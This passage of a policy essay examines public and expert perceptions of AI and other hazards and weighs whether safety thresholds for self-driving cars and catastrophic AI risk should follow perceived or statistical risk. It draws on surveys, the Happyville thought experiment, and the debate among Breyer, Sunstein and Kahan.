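Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of AI as one of 1,004 possible hazards. 1,506 people judged how risky the hazards were, and another 2,360 rated them on the nine qualities from the 1978 experiment, which together predicted about 82% of the variation in average perceived risk. But dread and unfamiliarity did not form two clearly separate dimensions. The main dimension correlated 0.82 with perceived risk, and novelty and lack of knowledge correlated with it at least as strongly as with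 the second. When this many hazards are compared, AI's position on two separate axes may mean less than the older studies suggest. The ratings were also collected before ChatGPT was released, when far fewer people had used AI.

The most detailed comparison of experts and the public comes from Germany. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, compares ratings from 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 of 71 short descriptions of things AI might do or become, from creating jobs to treating humans as a threat. Scores run from −100 to 100.

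| Average rating | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Personal risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Good or bad overall | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The experts thought most of these developments were more likely than the public did. The exceptions included AI destroying humanity and humans losing control of it, which the public thought more likely.

Brauner and colleagues emphasise that the public and experts weigh risk differently. In their statistical model, benefit affected the public's overall judgement about twice as strongly as risk, and the experts' about three times as strongly. But this difference in weighting seems to explain little of the disagreement. Putting the experts' risk and benefit ratings into the public's formula gives an overall score of about 0, slightly more favourable than the experts' own. The public judged AI more harshly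 because it saw more risk and less benefit. Better evidence could in principle settle a disagreement about how large the risks and benefits are, whereas a disagreement about how to weigh them would be about values.

Members of the public who saw more risk from AI also tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 for the experts). As with older technologies, people's general like or dislike of AI may be driving both ratings.

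It is also hard to say which group is mistaken. With nuclear power, researchers could compare the public's fears with reactor studies and, later, with a record of deaths. Whether public fear of AI looks exaggerated depends partly on which experts one asks. The German experts, mostly academics contacted through the researchers' own networks and publicly listed addresses, saw less risk than the public. The Delphi panel, which specialised in AI risk, gave many catastrophes a chance of more than one in ten.

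### Fearing AI and using it

More than a billion people use AI. The Australian National University's *AI Adoption in Australia* reports that generative AI has moved rapidly from a niche technology to a widely recognised and increasingly used one in that country. Under Starr's method of revealed preference, this use would suggest that people accept the risk from AI, regardless of what they tell interviewers.

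Using AI is weak evidence that someone accepts its worst risks, because giving it up would barely reduce their exposure. Someone who refuses to fly can't die as an airline passenger, but someone who refuses to use a chatbot is barely safer from an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over advanced AI. If AI carried a 5% risk of catastrophe and a billion users contributed equally to it, one user who gave AI up would reduce the risk by 1 in 20 billion and lose all of AI's benefits, so a person could sensibly use AI every day and still vote for a ten-year delay.

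People's use of AI is better evidence of their tolerance for everyday risks, such as wrong answers and leaked data, since they can avoid some of those by stopping. When the Queensland researchers asked what keeps people from using AI, 57% cited privacy and 32% distrust of the companies that make it. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* points out that people may not see many ordinary uses as hazards at all. Trusting AI to summarise a meeting doesn't show whether a person would accept the risk from a system that could design a virus.

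The same distinction makes it harder to compare the 94% figure with the forecasts Noetel uses. Respondents could have taken "AI systems" to mean the chatbots on their phones, while the forecasts concern the worst that any future AI might do. The questions about delay and a 1% risk refer to catastrophe, so they are more relevant to a threshold for advanced AI.

### How far the answers depend on the question

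Surveys in other countries have mostly asked how likely a disaster is, how worried people are or whether they want regulation. We can't work out from the answers what probability of disaster people would tolerate, because someone who thinks the risk is 20% may be more willing to accept it than someone who thinks it is 1%.

Even support for the same statement varies widely with the audience. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in 2023, and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Among 89 people who came to hear Soares speak about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026, 93% agreed before the talk.

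The audience's estimates of the risk also changed quickly. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 40–60% before the event to 60–80% about an hour later. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. They may have learned something or simply deferred to a persuasive speaker, but an opinion that shifts this much in an evening is a weak basis for a numerical limit.

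Survey results also depend on which answers people can choose. The Queensland survey made respondents choose between two concerns, and 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little, while 26% worried that it would regulate too much. Minderoo (2026) found that most support went to a balanced approach when Australians could choose it. Without that option, 69% preferred strict rules to minimal ones. A forced choice can show which way people lean, but it overstates how strongly they hold that view.

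Asking people whether AI presents a risk can also miss those who think the probability is small. In October 2025 the polling company Roy Morgan found that 25% of 3,543 Australians believed AI presented a risk of human extinction within 20 years, up from 20% in 2023. Some of the other 75% may think the chance is one in a thousand and not regard that as "a risk". They might well refuse to accept a 1% chance if a survey asked them about it.

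Few people treat AI as an urgent problem, whatever level of risk they say they would accept. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, although in various polls around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of it. In a separate test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective.

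Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, so they tested what moves people to act rather than what risk they would tolerate. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to a danger without precedent. If so, the low priority people give AI doesn't imply a high tolerance for its risks. But it does let politicians set a looser limit than the surveys suggest without much public backlash, at least until an accident makes AI harder to ignore.

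## Should thresholds follow perceived or statistical risk?

Portney (1992), an economist, asked readers of *Trouble in Happyville* to imagine running environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. Every resident blames a natural substance in the drinking water for the town's above-average cancer rate, and each is willing to pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The world's ten best risk assessors, several of whom work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer, have found no sign that the substance causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The director has explained this repeatedly and well, but the residents distrust all officials and are still frightened. Portney asked whether the yearly benefit of cleaning the water would be $1 million, nothing, or something in between.

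Economists usually measure a benefit by what people will pay for it, which here is $1 million, but the benefit is zero if measured by cancers prevented. The median American medical measure in a 1995 survey cost $19,000 for each year of life saved, so the same $1 million could save about 53 years of life elsewhere. If an early death takes away 35 years of life, as HSE estimates for accidents, that is equivalent to saving one or two lives every year.

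This comparison is only fair if the town would otherwise spend the money on medicine. If the residents would have spent it on holidays, they give up holidays to clean the water, and it is hard to see why an official should stop them. In Portney's second question, the money would come from a company that the residents sued for putting the substance in the water. Should it pay $1 million a year in damages, although the assessors still find no evidence of harm? A strict safety limit is closer to this second case, because the people who demand it often don't pay for it.

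### Why a director who trusts the tests might clean the water

*Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) compares two well-meaning directors. The populist director maximises welfare as judged by the residents' own beliefs about the risk, and so may clean the water. The paternalistic director uses the scientific estimate but may also clean the water, because frightened people change their behaviour.

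To see how, suppose that residents have three reasons for paying the $1,000. The amounts here are invented.

| Reason for paying | Each resident's yearly amount | Counts for a director who looks only at cancer | Counts for a paternalist who includes fear and behaviour | Counts for a populist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding cancers that the water doesn't cause | $500 | No | No | Yes |
| No longer having to buy bottled water | $300 | No | Yes | Yes |
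| Relief from worry | $200 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total for the town | $1 million | $0 | $500,000 | $1 million |

The savings on bottled water alone would justify a treatment plant costing $250,000 a year. A $400,000 plant would be justified only if the director also counted relief from worry, and only the populist would build one at $700,000.

Johansson-Stenman (2008) makes the case for counting worry in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*. In his model, a person's well-being depends on both real and perceived risk, because fear is itself unpleasant. An earlier version, *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?* (2003), starts from the premise that policy should serve people's welfare rather than their preferences, which sometimes means overruling them. He also considers paying for information to correct people's misperceptions of risk. A $100,000 campaign that ended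 the fear in Happyville would bring the same $500,000 benefit as the plant for a quarter of the price. Portney ruled this out by making the residents impossible to persuade, but real officials seldom know in advance whether people can be persuaded.

People who underestimate a risk may need regulation for a similar reason. In *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, Salanié and Treich found that in many situations the best change in policy depends on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's, not on whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk. For example, a water treatment plant saves money for people who wrongly fear clean water and protects the health of people who wrongly trust dirty water.

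Fear of self-driving cars affects whether people use them. Suppose a regulator required a safety feature that only reassured people, and this led them to take 10 million miles of trips by Waymo instead of with human drivers. At the crash rates Waymo publishes, there would be about 31 fewer injury crashes. But if the requirement delayed the service, and people travelled those 10 million miles with human drivers instead, there would be about 31 more.

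The argument therefore depends on whether the rule reassures people. A new treatment plant might instead convince the residents of Happyville that officials had been hiding something. Regulating in response to fear also gives campaigners and competing companies a reason to spread it. A director who responds to fear needs evidence about what people will do after the rule takes effect, which surveys of how worried they are don't provide.

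### The case for counting lives

Stephen Breyer, an American judge who later joined the Supreme Court, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm leads governments to spend heavily on tiny risks. One of his examples was a waste site in New Hampshire that was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. One company fought an order to spend another $9.3 million burning the soil to raise that number to 245 days, when the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, with some protection from political pressure, to set priorities across agencies.

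Sunstein made a related case in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that people often react to how vivid a disaster is and neglect how unlikely it is. He would rely on experts and cost-benefit analysis instead, partly because he expects many people would change their minds if they had the time and information to think the matter through.

The most cited evidence for this side is how much the cost of saving a year of life varies. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 American measures. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. In a later summary for NCPA, a think tank, Tengs reported that 185 of these measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. The same money spent on the most cost-effective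 measures could have saved 1,230,000 years. She and John Graham, who supervised the research, put the difference at 60,200 lives a year, and Graham called it "statistical murder".

The law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, showed that much of the money had never been spent. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency had never put 79 of them into effect. Yet Tengs said the study had treated only 20 of the 185 as wholly unimplemented. It must therefore have assumed some spending on at least 59 environmental rules that didn't exist. Nobody had even proposed the most expensive measure in the larger survey, which would have controlled chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion for each year of life saved.

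The study also counted some measures more than once, at very different costs. Controlling arsenic at glass plants, for example, appears at both $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved. The study left out non-fatal illnesses and damage to ecosystems. The environmental rules that Graham's supporters blamed for the waste accounted for little of it. Over half of the possible gain in lives came from medicine, about 5% from toxic substances, and less than 2% from moving money within the environmental agency. Tengs told the Senate that the research hadn't analysed the output of the regulatory system.

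Heinzerling's criticism largely refutes the claim that misguided regulation kills 60,000 Americans a year. It doesn't show that saving lives costs about the same across hazards, and even large errors would be unlikely to eliminate the nearly 150-fold gap between medicine and the control of toxic substances. But the agency had rejected many of the worst measures because they cost too much, which suggests that officials weren't simply following public fear. Britain's TPWS is better evidence for Breyer because the government did require it, at nearly nine times what it would pay to prevent a death on the roads.

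Heinzerling also objected to the study's discounting of future years of life by 5% a year, and this objection matters more for AI. At that rate, a billion deaths in 500 years count for less than one death today, and the death of all 8 billion people in 2100 would count as about 216 million deaths now. Tengs argued that without discounting, a government would always do better to invest its money and save more lives later. Heinzerling replied that this assumes the same lives can still be saved later. Nobody can wait 30 years and then prevent a cancer that today's pollution has already caused. The same seems true of extinction. A statistical estimate can therefore contain a large moral judgement about future people, and readers of the final figure may never notice it.

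### The case for listening to the public

Slovic and his colleagues think experts should take lay judgements seriously because people care about more than the number of deaths. The law professor Dan Kahan goes further. In *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), he calls Sunstein's view the "irrational weigher" model, in which people weigh risks against benefits, but badly. Kahan thinks people judge a hazard largely by how it fits their idea of a good society. Someone who admires markets and established authority may hear a call to regulate industry as an attack on both, and conclude that industry is safe.

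In an experiment that Kahan and colleagues published in 2017, participants read a table of results and had to work out whether a skin cream helped or harmed. People who were good with numbers did better. When the table was about gun control and crime instead, being good with numbers helped people much more if the right answer suited their politics. More thinking therefore won't always bring people closer to the experts, though Sunstein hopes it will, because some people will use it to defend what they already believe.

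Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, conclude that "a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing such perceptions" of risk as errors. They are right that a regulator who dismisses a fear may be dismissing the values behind it. But whether a gun law reduces crime doesn't depend on the values of the people who believe it does. Similarly, Happyville's residents are wrong that their water causes cancer, even though their preference for clean water over holidays deserves respect.

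Kahan and Slovic also offered an argument for their opponent's side. *Fear of Democracy* (2006), their review of Sunstein's book with Donald Braman and John Gastil, suggests that expert cost-benefit analysis may keep the law out of divisive fights over whose way of life it endorses. This works only while people accept the analysis as neutral, and the residents of Happyville no longer did. The review also points out a drawback, which is that the law no longer reflects people's views of an ideal society.

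Consent is a simpler argument for following perceived risk, but the argument looks stronger in Happyville than it usually is, because every resident there wants the plant. If 600 were afraid and 400 were not, a tax-funded plant would force the 400 to pay for something they thought useless. The frightened residents could buy their own filters instead. People can't buy that kind of individual protection against an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, so one side has to live with the other's choice.

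Public feeling may also give regulators no clear standard to follow. Slovic and colleagues warn that people may have no settled values about unfamiliar consequences. For example, someone may strongly want to avoid disasters, yet notice that a plane crash that kills 500 people upsets them no more than one that kills 300.

### Which fears about AI deserve weight

A regulator can take some public concerns into account and reject others. A reasonable test is whether people still hold a concern after receiving accurate information about the risk, whether they would apply it to other hazards too, and whether the risk estimate leaves it out. Much of the apparent demand for rail safety, for example, disappeared once researchers told people how many deaths each programme would prevent.

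*Catastrophic scale* justifies extra weight only for the largest disasters. Expected deaths already rise with the size of an accident, and most experiments found no public desire for additional weight. If a faulty update made a fleet of robotaxis kill 100 people in a day, the loss of life would be the same as if they had killed 100 people over a year. A disaster that killed hundreds of millions would be different because the survivors might be unable to recover, and even Sunstein wants to give it extra weight. Any further weight for extinction depends on a value judgment about the importance of future people.

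*Irreversibility* also matters, even when the chance of harm stays the same. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of bringing benefits worth 100 a year for ten years, and a 10% chance of doing 1,000 of harm a year instead. If a regulator can spot the harm and withdraw the technology after one year, the expected result is a gain of 800. If nobody can withdraw it, the expected result is a loss of 100. Waymo could recall its software when its cars passed stopped school buses, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Sunstein's general objection to precaution also applies here, because delay can do permanent harm too. People may die waiting for a medicine or a safer car.

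Fears about *lack of consent* express a defensible value. People who get little from a technology have a fair complaint if they must bear its risks, and HSE's stricter limit for the public partly reflects this. But pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, so if a robotaxi makes them safer, lack of consent is no reason to hold it to a stricter standard than the driver it replaces. The complaint is much stronger against an AI system that could cause a global catastrophe, because it exposes people in countries that have no say over the developer. Sunstein has argued that risks are involuntary to different degrees, depending mostly on how much people know about them and how hard they are to avoid. On that view, catastrophic AI risk is near the involuntary extreme.

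*Lack of control* can mean that one person can't control a risk or that nobody can. A car passenger may be afraid because she overrates her own driving, as many drivers do. To that extent her fear is an error, though a careful driver does give up an advantage by not driving. AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean that nobody could stop the system. That would make the harm larger and harder to end, so a good risk estimate should already include it, and a regulator who added a penalty for uncontrollability would count it twice. Researchers disagree about how likely loss of control is, with estimates from effectively zero to near certainty.

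*Novelty* matters because it makes estimates less reliable. Suppose analysts think a yearly risk is about 1 in 100,000, but it could just as easily be ten times higher or lower. The average of the three possibilities is about 1 in 27,000, nearly four times the middle one. This extra caution is part of the estimate and should shrink as evidence comes in. Waymo's cars now have enough of a record for reliable estimates of injury risk, but not of the risk of death. It is a mistake to fear a well-measured technology merely because it is recent, and that fear can lead to more deaths if it protects an older, deadlier rival, as it may have done for coal. Advanced AI is harder to judge because each new model may behave differently from the last, which would make the earlier record less useful.

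Of the reasons for a stricter limit, the dislike of being harmed by a machine is the hardest to defend. Suppose self-driving cars would kill 50 people a year where human drivers kill 100, and a government keeps them off the road until they are five times as safe as human drivers. While it waits, 50 more people die each year than if it had allowed the cars. To justify this, it would have to count a death caused by a machine as at least twice as bad as one caused by a person. Koopman and Widen would answer that someone should be responsible when a car drives negligently. I agree, but courts can make the company pay without a delay that lets more people die. Wolff might reply that safety policy has purposes besides saving lives, and a few people may still prefer the stricter limit after seeing the numbers, but they would need a reason to impose that preference on everyone else who uses the road.

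### When the harms can be counted

The dispute over whether to follow perceived or statistical risk is fairly manageable for self-driving cars, because analysts can measure injuries and should be able to measure deaths within a few years. There is a strong case for basing the limit on those measurements and letting public fear influence how the cars are introduced more than how safe they must be.

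An elected legislature has the best claim to decide which human driver self-driving cars should be compared with, and whether a lower overall risk can justify a higher risk for cyclists. These are choices about fairness that statistics can't settle. The British Parliament made the first when it chose the "careful and competent" driver. A regulator can then check whether the cars meet the standard, but it needs the companies' mileage as well as their crashes, and American rules don't require companies to report mileage. A company shouldn't set its own limit, even if it has the best data, because it earns money from every car it puts on the road.

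The public can contribute more to choosing the standard than to measuring the risk, through discussions like those the British government commissioned. Mistakes are also easier to correct here, because if a limit keeps safer cars off the road or lets dangerous ones on, Parliament can see this in the crash record and change the limit.

### When there is no record

The director of Happyville could rely on ten experts who had tested the water and agreed. There is no such test for the worst harms from AI, and the experts disagree. The "statistical" risk of these harms is what some well-informed people think it is, so choosing between perceived and statistical risk means choosing between different groups' perceptions.

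Experts lose much of their advantage when they have to go beyond their data. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. In other experiments, people gave ranges they thought were 98% certain to contain the true value, but 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside them.

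Experts can also fail to notice what an analysis leaves out. The same researchers showed people a diagram of everything that could stop a car from starting. People judged it about as complete when half the causes were missing as when all of them were shown, and so did mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience. A mechanic can learn about a missing cause from the next broken car, but anyone listing the ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe gets no such correction. Cole and Withey note that weather forecasters judge probabilities better than most people, and the likely reason is that they find out the next day whether it rained.

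This weakens Breyer's case for leaving the matter to experts, but it doesn't make the public's estimates more accurate. Most people know less than specialists about how models work or what it takes to grow a virus, and one persuasive talk can change their estimates a great deal. Experts are still the right people to ask about each step toward a disaster, but they have no special authority on how much risk the benefits justify or what the present generation owes to later ones.

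Even the method of combining the experts' estimates can decide whether a system meets a threshold. Suppose nine of ten assessors put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a million and the tenth puts it at 1 in 100. The median is 1 in a million, but the average is about 1 in 1,000. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, the system could pass on the median but exceed the limit a hundredfold on the average. Whoever picks the assessors and the method of combining their estimates can therefore in effect decide whether the system passes, while appearing only to measure the risk. If the developer makes these choices, outsiders have little reason to trust the result.

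A legislature is again the most legitimate body to set the limit. Experts from outside the companies should supply the risk estimates and publish the range of their disagreement. A panel of civil servants like the one Breyer proposed could compare AI with other dangers and point out inconsistencies, but it would lack the authority to decide what risk a whole population must bear. Surveys can show that people want caution but not what the limit should be, because few people have had reason to form a view on the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

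National legislatures also answer to a smaller share of the people at risk from AI than of those at risk from cars. If a robotaxi law is too lax, the victims are mostly people who can vote against the government that passed it. A catastrophe from an American or Chinese model could kill people everywhere, most of whom have no vote in either country. An international agreement would give more of them a say, through their governments, but it would take longer to reach, and a country that expected to lead in AI might refuse to sign. Later generations have no vote under any arrangement, so their interests depend on how much weight the people who set the limit give them.
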